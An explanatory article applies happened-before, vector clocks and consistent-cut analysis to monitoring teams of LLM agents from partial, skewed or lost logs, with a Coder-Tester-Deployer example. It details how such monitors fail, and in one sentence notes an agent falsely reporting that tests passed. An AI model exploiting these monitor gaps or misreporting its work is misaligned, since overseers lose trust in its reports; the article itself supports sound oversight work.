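# Happened-before and vector clocks for monitoring many LLM agents: what can be soundly concluded from partial logs

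## The setting and one worked example

Distributed computing is the study of systems in which several computers work at the same time, have no common clock and learn about one another only through messages. No machine in such a system observes all events in the order they happened. In 1978 Leslie Lamport defined happened-before, a relation that orders two events only when the sequence of events on each machine and the messages between machines guarantee that order. Vector clocks, introduced a decade later, are lists of counters that let a reader of the logs recover this relation. Programmers have long used happened-before and vector clocks to debug distributed software and to check it while it runs. Teams of AI agents now produce similar logs, in which some events have no fixed order and some records are missing. Anyone checking such a team for unsafe behaviour has to work out which conclusions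 the logs support.

### Agents, harnesses and logs

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with its own context and tools. The context is the text the model receives at each step: its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its earlier actions. A tool is an operation the model can request in a fixed format, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search. The model only writes the request. The software around it, called the harness, executes the request, adds the result to the context, delivers messages to and from other agents, and can log all of this.

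*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. Each had a shell and a file editor in its own sandbox, a small virtual machine with no internet access whose only link to the outside was a pipe to a gateway. The gateway passed on calls to the model and requests to two shared stores: a Git repository, which held the proof files, and a Postgres database, where the agents claimed tasks, left notes for one another and logged finished work. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

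They can also be fast. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a system at the software company Cursor in which planner agents split a goal into pieces and hundreds of worker agents carry them out at once. At its peak the system makes around 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) per second, compared with roughly 1,000 per hour for its predecessor. One failure mode Lin lists is that two planners, unaware of each other, implement the same concept in different ways. Teams of agents are also now an ordinary product feature. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation describes a command that divides one task among several named agents, which run in parallel and post to a shared message board while another agent verifies the results.

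According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can export a record of each prompt, model request and tool result, with a timestamp and a sequence number. The records omit the text of prompts by default. An administrator can switch on the recording of tool outputs, but a call that ends in an error leaves no output record, and neither does a web search that moved to the background while it ran. The sequence counter restarts with each new process, so within one resumed session a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one, or the same number. Anthropic advises sorting a session's events by timestamp and using the sequence number only to break ties, and it gives the same rule for Cowork, another of its agent products. This rule is sensible for a single session, but much less so for a thousand agents on a thousand virtual machines.

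### Agents as processes

The theory of distributed computing is about processes, units that each carry out one step after another and exchange messages. To apply it here, one has to treat each agent as a process. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, make the case for doing so, on the strength of four properties that they find on both sides:

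- Independence: an agent has its own context and only a partial view of the task, much as a node in a network has local memory and no global clock.
- Communication: agents divide and combine their work through messages.
- Concurrency: they work simultaneously, and so may act on stale information or overwrite one another's progress.
- Fallibility: agents hallucinate, stall or pass on wrong results, where machines crash, fall out of step or return corrupted data.

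Teams of LLM agents can fail in ways familiar from distributed systems. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents coding jobs of twenty subtasks each. When the agents chose their own subtasks, they edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's changes, replaced files a teammate had written in an earlier round, and started on subtasks whose prerequisites did not yet exist. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams whose subtasks the experimenters had assigned in advance. The evidence is limited to small teams, each built on a single model, and to tasks whose dependencies were fixed beforehand.

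Mieczkowski and colleagues also point out differences between LLM agents and the machines in traditional distributed systems. Agents write to each other in natural language, which can be ambiguous, while machines follow formally specified protocols. Traditional models also often assume well-defined failures, such as crashes, while an LLM's failures can be semantic and probabilistic. Ambiguity matters little for ordering events, because even an ambiguous message is sent before it is received. Semantic failures are more serious because they affect how far a record can be trusted. A crashed machine stops sending messages, but an agent can send a well-formed report that the tests passed when they did not.

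The match on communication also looks looser than the list suggests. The conflicts that Mieczkowski and colleagues measured arose in shared files, and Anthropic's 1,000 agents coordinated through a database. If one agent writes a note in a shared file or database and another reads it, information passes between them as it would in a message, but a log of messages alone doesn't record it.

### A patch, a test and a deployment

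Three agents are enough to raise most of the difficulties. A Coder writes a piece of software, a Tester tests it and a Deployer puts it into service. This example is a variant of one in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), where a test runner and a security agent check a patch in parallel and a third agent decides whether to merge it. Following Bollig, an event is one observable step of one agent: a send, a receive, or a local action such as a tool call or a decision.

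| Agent | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | a1 | writes version 1 |
| Coder | a2 | sends version 1 to the Tester |
| Tester | b1 | receives version 1 |
| Tester | b2 | records a pass |
| Tester | b3 | sends the pass to the Deployer |
| Tester | b4 | finds a failure in version 1 |
| Tester | b5 | sends a failure notice to the Deployer |
| Deployer | c1 | receives the pass |
| Deployer | c2 | deploys version 1 |

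A failure can follow a pass. In Bollig's case, too, the checks required for a merge can succeed before another check, still running, finds a regression. No receive event matches b5 because the failure notice is still in transit when the log ends.

An event and its record are different things. The event b4 is the Tester's discovery of the failure. Its record is an entry that the Tester's harness writes and sends to whoever watches the team, and b4 can happen without that entry ever arriving.

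### Alarm, all-clear, unknown

Runtime verification, or runtime monitoring, uses the events a running system emits to check it against a formal specification. In a distributed system, the relevant events come from several places, so their records are usually forwarded to one monitor. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives that monitor three possible answers, which amount to an alarm (a violation occurred), an all-clear (none occurred) and unknown (there is not enough evidence to tell).

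T is the set of events in the stretch of the run under review, and R is the set of events whose records the monitor holds. If nobody forges records, R is a subset of T. The monitor has only R, but its verdict is about T. Its alarms are sound if it raises them only when T contains a violation, and its all-clears are sound if it gives them only when T contains none. One can hold without the other. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at every gap in the log never gives a false all-clear, but many of its alarms will be false. Kekatos and colleagues therefore require both. They regard a false all-clear as worse than a missed detection, since whoever receives it cannot tell it from the report of a clean system.

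A monitor can be sound by always answering "unknown". Completeness requires it to reach a verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) also divides completeness into two kinds. A violation-complete monitor rejects every run that breaks the rule, and a satisfaction-complete monitor accepts every run that keeps it. The paper proves that no monitor can be sound and complete in both ways unless the rule is trivial. The proof allows runs of any length, including the empty run, and treats verdicts as final. The empty run either keeps the rule or breaks it, so a monitor that is complete in both ways must give a verdict before the first event. That verdict then applies to every continuation, so if it is sound, either all runs keep the rule or all runs break it.

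This limit applies even to a monitor with a perfect log. A finite log can show that something bad has happened, but generally not that nothing bad ever will. An all-clear on a team of agents is therefore best read as a claim about a closed stretch of the run, such as everything up to c2.

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) uses a more modest notion of completeness that suits imperfect logs better. It requires a monitor to give a verdict as soon as the specification has the same truth value on every extension of the monitor's current knowledge. By this standard, "unknown" is the right answer exactly when two runs fit the evidence equally well and one breaks the rule while the other keeps it. Kekatos and colleagues prove that this will sometimes happen to a monitor with a deadline.

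The evidence needed for a verdict depends on the rule. If the rule forbids deploying any version for which the Tester has found a failure, the records of b4 and c2, with proof that b4 came earlier, would establish a violation that no further record could undo. If the rule instead forbids deployment without an earlier pass, a violation depends partly on the absence of that pass. A monitor that holds c2 but has lost the records of b2, b3 and c1 would raise a false alarm if it treated the lack of a recorded pass as proof that none occurred. An alarm under this rule therefore needs complete records, as an all-clear usually does.

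### Two ways for a log to be partial

The word "partial" covers two largely unrelated defects. The first is that a log can leave the order of some events undetermined, even when all nine records have arrived. Each agent's events come in sequence, and a2 comes before b1 and b3 before c1 because a message cannot arrive before it is sent. But no message leads from b4 to c2 or from c2 to b4, so the sends and receives alone leave that pair unordered. The theory calls such events "concurrent", even though they may be hours apart. This sense is narrower than that of Mieczkowski and colleagues, who use the word for agents working simultaneously.

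A log can also lack records. If the Tester's harness loses its connection after b3, the monitor holds seven genuine records with no sign of a failure in them. Kekatos and colleagues call an event "missing" while the monitor does not hold it and "lost" if it never arrives. They stress that the monitor cannot distinguish an idle agent from one whose reports have not arrived.

Sorting the log by timestamp, as Anthropic advises for a single session, can give the wrong order across machines because of clock skew, the difference between what two clocks show at the same instant. Suppose the Tester's machine stamps b4, the failure, at 120 milliseconds past noon, and the Deployer's machine stamps c2, the deployment, at 150. The sorted log puts the failure first. But if the Tester's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the Deployer's, b4 happened at 170 on the Deployer's clock, after the deployment. If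 the Tester's clock is instead 50 milliseconds ahead, a pass that takes 10 milliseconds to arrive appears in the sorted log as received before it was sent.

In *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024), each monitor has a local clock that may drift, so it can date events only approximately and may be unable to order events on different subsystems. Kekatos and colleagues give no guarantees for sequences whose steps are closer together than the bound on the skew. At Cursor's peak of 1,000 commits per second, commits are one millisecond apart on average, so even a small skew could put many of them in the wrong order.

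Even perfect clocks would not show whether a message had been delivered. Suppose b4 precedes c2 by 30 milliseconds. The sorted log then has the two events in the right order, but it does not show that word of the failure had reached the Deployer. Bollig makes this point about the original case, where a monitor using a log sorted by send time would find the failure before the decision and block the merge, even though the agent making the decision has seen only the pass. Log records can also be late or lost, like any other message. If the record of b4 is still in transit when the monitor gives its verdict, sorting cannot help, because a sorted list does not show that a record is missing.

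Someone investigating the deployment of version 1 would want to know at least three things. The first is whether there was a pass before the deployment, which determines whether the team followed its rule that only tested versions go into service. The second is whether the Deployer had information about the failure when it deployed, which determines whether it ignored a warning or acted properly on what it had. The third is whether b4 or c2 came first in time. If the deployment came first, no failure notice, however fast, could have prevented it.

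## Happened-before and the clocks that record it

To determine whether the Deployer acted on a pass, and whether news of the failure could have reached it, we need to know which events could have led to which. We can work this out without any clock, from the order of each agent's steps and the messages between agents. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defined the relation needed for this.

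### Three conditions

Happened-before, written →, is the smallest relation on the events of all processes that satisfies three conditions:

1. If a and b are events of the same process and a comes before b, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

"Smallest" means that the relation orders only the pairs of events that the conditions require. In the example, b2 → b3 and c1 → c2 by condition 1, and b3 → c1 by condition 2, so b2 → c2 by condition 3. No such chain connects b4 and c2 in either direction, so they are concurrent in Lamport's sense, meaning that they are distinct events and neither happened before the other.

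Happened-before is a strict partial order, which means that it is transitive and no event precedes itself. Condition 3 makes it transitive. Lamport assumes that no event precedes itself, because a system where one did would make no physical sense. In a real run, each link in a chain leads to a later moment, whether it runs from one event of an agent to the next or from a send to its receipt, so no chain can return to its start. Two events also cannot each precede the other, since by condition 3 each would then precede itself. If the records in a log form a loop, at least one of them is wrong.

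Concurrency is not transitive. The event b4 is concurrent with both c1 and c2, but c1 → c2. We therefore cannot sort events into groups that happened "at the same time". Schwarz and Mattern, in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, discuss a monitoring algorithm by Spezialetti and Kearns that numbers stretches of each process and treats two events as concurrent if their numbers are equal. Equality is transitive, so this cannot be right in general, and Cooper and Marzullo found a scenario in which the algorithm misses a global event. If that event were a violation, the monitor would wrongly report no violation.

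Lamport also reads a → b to mean that a could have causally affected b. So b2 → c2 shows that information about the pass could have reached the deployment, but not that the Deployer used it. Concurrency is the stronger finding because it rules out influence in either direction, at least through the messages the relation counts. Lamport counts only messages that processes actually sent, whereas special relativity, which inspired the definition, orders events by the signals that could have passed between them.

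### One number per event

Lamport's paper also introduces a simple clock that respects this order. Each process, here an agent, keeps a counter, raises it between successive events and attaches its value to every message. When an agent receives a message, it sets its counter to a value that is no lower than the current one and higher than the one in the message. In the simplest version, each local event or send raises the counter by one, and each receive sets it to one more than the larger of the agent's current value and the value in the message.

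Every link in a chain raises the number, so if a → b, then a has the smaller number. The reverse does not hold. In the example, b4 gets 6 and c2 gets 7, but they are concurrent. Lamport shows that no other numbering would fix this. If a smaller number always meant precedence, concurrent events would have to have equal numbers. Both c1 and c2 are concurrent with b4, so both would have the same number as b4. But c1 → c2, so c1 must have a smaller number than c2.

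These numbers are still useful for sorting a log. Sorting by them, with ties broken by a fixed order of the agents, puts all events in a single list in which no receipt comes before its send. Skewed timestamps don't guarantee this. But the list is only one of several that fit the messages equally well. Schwarz and Mattern point out that when two events are concurrent, the one that occurred first can have the higher number. In the example, the failure comes before the deployment in the sorted list, whatever the actual times were.

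*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the order given by such clocks as a superset of happened-before, and as good enough for most applications. It isn't good enough for a monitor that raises an alarm because one event happened before another, since the clock numbers can only rule that out. If a's number is not smaller than b's, then a did not happen before b.

### One number per agent

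To recover happened-before exactly, one could attach to each event its whole causal past, meaning all events that happened before it together with the event itself. Then a → b exactly when a is in the causal past of b and the two are different events. These sets would grow with the length of the run. But a causal past that contains an agent's fifth event also contains its first four, so it is enough to store how many events of each agent it contains. A vector clock is this list of counts. Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern arrived at it independently in the late 1980s. The rules are:

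- Each agent starts with a list of zeros, one entry for every agent.
- At each event, the agent adds one to its own entry. The resulting list is the event's stamp.
- Each message carries the stamp of its send.
- At a receive, the agent first takes the larger of the two values in each entry, comparing its own list with the one in the message, and then adds one to its own entry.

In the Rutgers University course notes, the receiver takes the maximum before adding one, while Schwarz and Mattern add one first. Both orders give the same result, because no message can contain a higher count of the receiver's events than the receiver's own count.

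The example then has these stamps, with entries in the order Coder, Tester, Deployer:

| Event | What happens | Lamport's number | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Coder writes version 1 | 1 | [1,0,0] |
| a2 | Coder sends it | 2 | [2,0,0] |
| b1 | Tester receives it | 3 | [2,1,0] |
| b2 | Tester records a pass | 4 | [2,2,0] |
| b3 | Tester sends the pass | 5 | [2,3,0] |
| b4 | Tester finds a failure | 6 | [2,4,0] |
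| b5 | Tester sends a failure notice | 7 | [2,5,0] |
| c1 | Deployer receives the pass | 6 | [2,3,1] |
| c2 | Deployer deploys version 1 | 7 | [2,3,2] |

One stamp is smaller than another if the two differ and none of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry in the other. The stamp of b2, [2,2,0], is smaller than that of c2, [2,3,2], so the pass happened before the deployment. Neither b4 nor c2 has the smaller stamp, because b4 has the larger Tester entry (4 against 3) and c2 has the larger Deployer entry (2 against 0), so these two events are concurrent. The 3 in the stamp of c2 also shows that the Deployer's information about the Tester extended only to b3, one step before the failure.

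### Why the comparison is exact

V(e) is the stamp of event e. For any two different events e and f, e → f exactly when V(e) is smaller than V(f). The proof here follows Schwarz and Mattern.

The rules make each agent's entry in V(e) equal to the number of that agent's events in the causal past of e. We can check this by going through the events in any order that respects →. At a local event or a send, the causal past is that of the agent's previous event plus the new event, and the rule adds one to the agent's own entry. At a receive, the causal past combines the pasts of the agent's previous event and the send, and adds the receive itself. If one of these two pasts contains some agent's first three events and the other contains its first five, together they contain its first five, so the combined count is the larger of the two. The rule computes this maximum for each agent, then adds one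 to the receiving agent's entry for the receive.

Suppose e → f. The causal past of f contains that of e, so no entry of V(e) is larger than the matching entry of V(f). f is in its own causal past but not in that of e, since otherwise each would precede the other. The entry for f's agent is therefore strictly larger in V(f) than in V(e), so V(e) is smaller than V(f).

For the other direction, suppose that V(e) is smaller than V(f), and that e is the m-th event of some agent. That agent's entry is m in V(e), so it is at least m in V(f). The causal past of f therefore contains at least m of the agent's events. These start from the agent's first event and have no gaps, so they include the m-th, which is e. The stamps differ, so e and f are different events, and e → f.

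The second half of the proof uses only a single entry, which gives a shortcut. If we know which agent each event belongs to, then e → f exactly when the count for e's agent is at least as high in V(f) as in V(e). Two comparisons of single numbers therefore determine whether b4 and c2 are ordered, and in which direction, however many agents the team has.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on four premises:

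1. One sequence: the events of each agent come one after another.
2. Stamped channels: whenever one agent can affect another, the sender's vector travels along and the receiver merges it into its own.
3. Honest stamps: each agent adds exactly one to its own entry at each event, and nobody alters a vector afterwards.
4. Identifiable agents: each entry belongs to one agent, and no other agent ever adds to it.

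Violating these premises can hide real precedence or create false precedence. If a channel carries no stamps (Lamport's example is a telephone call between two users), the vectors omit the orderings that depend on it. Any precedence they show is still real, but two events that appear concurrent may not be. Almeida, Baquero and Fonte note in *Interval Tree Clocks* that if two agents share an entry, the resulting order can still be compatible with happened-before, but some concurrent events appear ordered. Lamport's clock is the extreme case, in which all processes share one entry. Numbering an agent's parallel steps as if they ran in sequence also creates false precedence, and dishonest stamps can cause either error.

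An alarm that depends on b4 preceding c2 would therefore still be valid with an unstamped channel, but not with a shared entry. The reverse is true of the finding that no word of the failure had reached the Deployer.

Bollig applies vector clocks to LLM agents and builds the premises into the formal model. The model has a finite set of participants, each participant's events are in linear order, and each receive obtains the monitoring data that the matching send emitted. These premises are reasonable in Bollig's framework, ZipperGen, where a programmer writes the whole workflow in advance and the software derives each agent's part from it. In many harnesses, however, the LLM decides how many tools to call at once and when to bring in another agent.

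### Parallel calls, queued messages and resumed sessions

A model can request several tool calls in a single turn. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, these calls are unordered, and the developer can run them at the same time or one after another in any order. Anthropic requires only that all the results go back to the model together in the next message, each with the identifier of its call.

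Suppose the Deployer requests the Tester's latest result and the deployment of version 1 in the same turn. A harness that numbers calls in the order listed will stamp the check as earlier than the deployment, so a monitor for the rule "check before deploying" will report no violation. But the deployment may have run first, and either way the model requested it without seeing the result.

The fix is to treat each call as a separate process. The agent's own sequence then contains only the request and the return of the results. Each call falls between these two events, and the calls are unordered relative to each other. Lamport remarked that it would be trivial to let a process split in this way, and Bollig does something similar by giving simultaneous reviews separate participants. Developers can also turn off parallel calls for Claude, which limits it to at most one tool at a time. The calls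 then really do happen in sequence, but the agent is slower.

When a message is queued while an agent is working, its receipt could be either its arrival in the queue or its insertion into the context. GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* describes such a queue for messages meant to redirect an agent in the middle of a turn. The software inserts the message into the conversation before the next request to the model. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the message takes effect only after that call. If the turn ends first, the message moves to the next turn.

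The choice of which event counts as the receive can change whether two events are ordered or concurrent. Suppose the failure notice reaches the Deployer's queue after the model has committed to the deployment but before the command runs. If arrival counts as the receive, it gets the stamp [2,5,2] and the deployment gets [2,5,3], so the failure happened before the deployment. If insertion counts, the deployment keeps its stamp [2,3,2] and is concurrent with the failure. An investigator needs the second version to judge whether the model ignored a warning, and the first to judge whether the harness could have stopped the command. It seems best to record both events and to treat the queue as a process with its own entry. Lamport noticed the same ambiguity in 1978. Receiving a message might mean that the computer sets an interrupt bit or that it runs the program that handles the interrupt, and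 the choice changes the order of events.

Batching is easier to handle. OpenClaw, which can send chat messages into a running session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, collects messages for a short time and passes them on as one request. The standard definitions match each receive with a single send, but the proof also holds for a receive with several sends, as long as the receiver takes the maximum over all their stamps. If the batch keeps only the last message's stamp, some orderings are lost.

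Long sessions can also cause errors in numbering events. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents several operations on a thread, its term for a conversation between a user and the agent. Codex can compact a thread's history, resume the thread later, or roll it back by dropping the last few turns from the context. None of these operations undoes an event. A message was still sent even if Codex later drops the turn that contained it. The event counter must therefore not go back with the context, or two different events would get the same number.

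Compaction leaves the sequence of an agent's events intact but weakens what one can infer from that sequence. The causal past of a later event still includes everything the agent read before it, although the model may now have only a summary. After a rollback, the dropped turns likewise still happened before later events, even if they can now influence those events only through files, other agents or other traces outside the context.

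Resuming is safe if the harness saves the vector with the thread, but it may not. Claude Code's sequence counter, for example, restarts with each new process. If the Tester's session restarted after b3 with a vector of zeros, its next event, the failure, would get the stamp [0,1,0]. This is smaller than the stamp of b1, so the Tester would seem to have found a failure in version 1 before receiving it. It is also smaller than the stamp of c2, so a monitor looking for ignored warnings would raise a false alarm.

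### Agents that appear during the run

The vector clock rules give every agent an entry from the start, but teams of LLM agents often grow as they work. An agent can start sub-agents, which Anthropic says have their own context windows, work independently and return results. Anthropic also says that one Claude Code command splits a large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents.

In theory this is a small problem. Schwarz and Mattern suggest treating a new process as one that existed all along but was silent, and its creation as a message that activates it. In practice, a stamp can be a set of pairs, each with an agent's identifier and a count, where a missing agent counts as zero. Merging two stamps keeps the higher count for each agent. If the Tester starts a helper at an event stamped [2,2,0], the helper's first event gets the stamp {Coder: 2, Tester: 2, Helper: 1}.

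This works if identifiers are unique. OpenAI's software looks suitable because its record of a call between agents contains the sender's thread identifier and, if there is a new thread, that thread's identifier. The risk of duplicates is greatest when a harness copies an agent. Sub-agents normally start with a fresh context, but Anthropic's forks inherit the parent's conversation. If a harness also copied the parent's clock and let both agents keep using the same entry, it would violate the fourth premise.

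Suppose the harness copies the Tester just after b1. The original records the pass and sends it, as before. The copy's next event is finding the failure, which gets the stamp [2,2,0]. The pass has the same stamp, which is smaller than the deployment's. The vectors therefore put the failure before the deployment, although no message connects the two. Codex gives a forked thread a new identifier, which avoids the problem if the clock uses that identifier.

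Entries are also hard to remove. If a harness deletes the entry of a finished sub-agent, its count is treated as zero, and an event that followed the sub-agent's work can look concurrent with it. Almeida and colleagues report that most earlier schemes could remove an identifier only once all active processes agreed, so one unreachable process could block the removal. Amazon's database Dynamo deletes old, inactive entries anyway, with some risk that outdated data will reappear.

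Their own solution, interval tree clocks, needs neither a central list of identifiers nor agreement among all agents. The first agent owns the whole interval from 0 to 1. An agent creates another by splitting its share and giving the new agent part of it. Each agent records an event by raising a counter on some part of its own share only. When two agents join, their shares merge, and the result can be split again. No two agents hold the same part of the interval at the same time, so the fourth premise holds even though parts can change owners.

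However, a sub-agent that crashes without joining keeps its share of the interval, and restoring an old copy of an agent would duplicate a share. Because parts of the interval pass between agents and an event can raise the counters by more than one, a monitor can still compare two stamps but can no longer tell from them that the Deployer had information up to exactly the Tester's third event.

### How many numbers a stamp needs

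A team of 1,000 agents needs vectors with 1,000 entries. Charron-Bost (1990), in *Concerning the size of clocks*, proved that shorter vectors do not work if one knows only the number of processes. The proof uses the dimension of a partial order, which is the smallest number of complete orderings of the events such that one event precedes another in the partial order exactly when it does so in all of them. Vectors of numbers can represent a partial order only if they have at least as many entries as its dimension, and for every n there is a run of n processes whose happened-before relation has dimension n. Schwarz and Mattern add that the theorem is about vectors compared entry by entry. One could pack a whole vector into a single large number, and how much information a timestamp must contain was still an open problem when they wrote.

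A simple team structure, such as an orchestrator that exchanges messages with workers that never contact one another, hardly reduces the number of entries each stamp needs if every event must get its final stamp at once. *Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality* (Vaidya and Kulkarni, 2016) shows that with n processes, the stamps still need n entries if the entries are whole numbers, and n − 1 if they can be any real numbers (for n of at least 3).

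A short argument shows that stamps need at least n − 1 entries. Let each of the n − 1 workers send the orchestrator one message, and suppose that stamps have at most n − 2 entries. For each entry, pick a worker whose stamp has the highest value there. This picks at most n − 2 workers, so at least one is left over. Let that worker's message arrive last. Just before it arrives, the orchestrator has received the messages of all the picked workers, so its stamp is at least as high as the leftover worker's in every entry. Comparing the two stamps would then wrongly indicate that the leftover worker's send happened before the orchestrator's latest event, although the message is still in transit. If that message were a failure notice, the monitor would conclude that the orchestrator had already received it.

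Stamps can be much shorter if part of a stamp can be filled in later. In Vaidya and Kulkarni's algorithm for this case, the stamp of a worker's event consists of four integers: the worker's identifier, the event's position in the worker's sequence, the latest orchestrator event that preceded it, and the orchestrator event that received the worker's next message. The fourth integer is filled in when that message arrives. The worker's event preceded an event at another agent exactly when the orchestrator's receipt of that message did.

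In general, the algorithm needs 2c + 2 integers, where c is the size of a set of processes that includes at least one end of every channel. In Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents, all communication between agents went through two shared stores. If each store counted as a process, c would be 2, and six integers would replace about a thousand. Each store would have to handle its requests in one sequence and pass on stamps. The delay matters little to a monitor that reviews a completed part of a run, but a monitor deciding whether to block an action may be unable to wait.

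Full vectors may be small enough to use anyway. Almeida and colleagues put a plain vector for 128 processes at 512 bytes, or 2,560 bytes if each counter comes with a 128-bit identifier. At the same sizes per entry, 1,000 agents would need 4,000 or 20,000 bytes per stamp. In simulations with 128 processes, interval tree clocks took slightly more than 170 bytes when the set of processes was fixed, and just under 2,900 when processes kept splitting and joining. The second figure is larger than the vector with identifiers, but those simulations ran for 100,000 rounds with a split in each, and a vector that kept an entry for every process ever created would have become far larger. These sizes are averages for the simulated patterns, and interval tree clocks are still subject to Charron-Bost's bound.

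Tree clocks save time rather than space. Merging two ordinary vectors means going through every entry, even if only one has changed. *A Tree Clock Data Structure for Causal Orderings in Concurrent Executions* (Mathur, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tree that stores the same counts and also records through which process each count arrived. If the receiver already has more recent information about a process than the sender has, it also has everything the sender learned through that process, so the merge can skip that branch. On traces of multi-threaded programs, computing happened-before became 2.97 times as fast on average. A tree clock still has an entry for every thread, and in the worst case the computation takes time on the order of the number of events times the number of threads, as it does with vectors. For LLM agents, the time spent merging is negligible next to a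 model call, so tree clocks would mostly help a central monitor that processes a very large log.

Such a monitor may not need vectors in the messages. In a method by Fowler and Zwaenepoel that Schwarz and Mattern describe, each message carries only the number of its send event, and a program reconstructs the full vectors afterwards by following these links back. Schwarz and Mattern consider reconstruction attractive when events are rare and each one produces a large record anyway, which is largely true of LLM agents. But a lost record can break the chain of links. A full stamp doesn't depend on that chain. For example, [2,3,2] on the record of c2 shows that three of the Tester's events came before the deployment, even if the records of all three are lost.

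Another way to save space is to give up exactness. *Plausible clocks* (Torres-Rojas and Ahamad, 1999) proposes clocks that order events with good accuracy and whose size does not depend on the number of processes. These clocks can make concurrent events look ordered, but they never make ordered events look concurrent. If such a clock shows b4 and c2 as concurrent, they are concurrent. A monitor would need further evidence before raising an alarm because the clock shows the failure before the deployment.

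## Properties of the whole system that possibly or definitely held

Vector clocks show how two events relate, but many safety rules are about what several agents are doing at the same time. For example, a team might require at least one reviewer to be on duty during every deployment. Checking this rule requires knowing which local states of the agents could have existed together. The log usually allows many combinations and doesn't show which occurred.

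### Consistent cuts

A consistent cut is a set of events that contains the causal past of each of its members. It represents a global state that the system may have passed through, in which exactly the events in the set have happened. In the example, a cut can be written as three counts, so (2,3,1) means that the Coder's first two events, the Tester's first three and the Deployer's first have happened. The cut (2,2,1) is inconsistent, because the Deployer would have received a pass that the Tester had not yet sent.

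A cut is consistent if no event in it has a vector clock stamp that counts more events of any agent than the cut contains. The cut (2,2,1) is inconsistent because the stamp of c1, [2,3,1], counts three Tester events and the cut contains only two. An event's stamp also gives the smallest consistent cut that contains the event, which is (2,3,2) for the deployment, c2.

The Coder, Tester and Deployer have 3, 6 and 3 local states, counting the state before each agent's first event, so there are 54 combinations. The messages rule out 40 of them, because the Tester cannot start until the Coder has finished and the Deployer cannot start until b3 has happened. The other 14 are the consistent cuts. The table sorts them by level, the number of events each cut contains.

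| Level | Consistent cuts | Those with the failure found and version 1 not yet deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | none |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | none |
| 2 | (2,0,0) | none |
| 3 | (2,1,0) | none |
| 4 | (2,2,0) | none |
| 5 | (2,3,0) | none |
| 6 | (2,4,0), (2,3,1) | (2,4,0) |
| 7 | (2,5,0), (2,4,1), (2,3,2) | (2,5,0), (2,4,1) |
| 8 | (2,5,1), (2,4,2) | (2,5,1) |
| 9 | (2,5,2) | none |

Consistent cuts form a lattice, which here means that the union and intersection of any two are also consistent cuts. A run follows a path through this lattice from the empty cut to the full one, adding one event at a time. The example has six such paths, because the first five events can only come in one order, but b4 and b5 can then interleave with c1 and c2 in any way. The team took one of these paths, but the messages do not show which.

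### Possibly and definitely

In *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, Cooper and Marzullo (1991) proposed two questions that can be answered despite this uncertainty. A property possibly held if it is true in at least one consistent cut. Every consistent cut lies on some path, because the events in the cut can be ordered before all the others. A property definitely held if every path passes through a cut where it is true, though the cut may differ between paths.

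The search for "possibly" checks the lattice level by level. If no cut on the current level has the property, the monitor builds the next level by adding one event to each cut in every way that keeps the cut consistent. It stops when it finds a cut with the property or reaches the full log.

To check for "definitely", the monitor discards every cut that has the property and builds the next level only from the remaining cuts. These are the cuts a run could reach without the property ever holding. If no cuts remain at some level, the property definitely held. If the cut containing the full log remains, at least one path avoids the property.

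Three properties of the example show the possible outcomes:

- "Failure found, not yet deployed" is true in four cuts, so it held possibly. The search for "definitely" discards (2,4,0) on level 6 but keeps (2,3,1), from which a run can continue through (2,3,2) and (2,4,2) to the end. On this path the Deployer deploys before the Tester finds the failure. The property therefore did not hold definitely.
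- "Passed, not yet deployed" is true in (2,2,0), the only cut on level 4. No path can avoid this cut, so the property held definitely.
- "Deployed without a pass" would need a cut with both of the Deployer's events and at most one of the Tester's. No consistent cut is like this, so the property did not hold even possibly.

Each of these three properties depends on only two events, so comparing the two events' stamps would have given the same answers. For two different events e and f in the log, "e has happened and f has not" definitely held if and only if e → f, and possibly held if and only if f did not happen before e. The lattice becomes useful when a property involves more than two events.

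### What the monitor can report

If an unsafe state definitely held, the monitor can raise an alarm, because the state occurred at some point in the run. It may have lasted only a millisecond, and the result doesn't show when it occurred. If no consistent cut contains the unsafe state, the monitor can give an all-clear for the stretch of the run that the log covers. If the state possibly held but did not definitely hold, the verdict is "unknown".

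In the example, a monitor could report that version 1 passed before it went into service and that it was never in service without a pass. The second statement would no longer follow if the log had lost the message from b3 to c1. The monitor could not tell from the messages whether the Tester found the failure before the deployment.

These verdicts assume complete records and no false orderings. An ordering missing from the log is less harmful because it only adds cuts and paths to the lattice, which still contains the path the team actually took. A missing ordering can therefore turn an alarm or an all-clear into "unknown", but it cannot produce a false alarm or a false all-clear. A false ordering can remove the actual path from the lattice, and then either verdict may be wrong.

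A "possibly" result does not show that the state occurred or how probable it was. Five of the six paths in the example pass through "failure found, not yet deployed", but this does not make the probability five in six. If the Deployer always deploys within a second of receiving a pass and the Tester's remaining checks take ten minutes, the sixth path is by far the most likely. A monitor that raised an alarm for every "possibly" result would raise a false one whenever the unsafe state was possible but the agents had avoided it.

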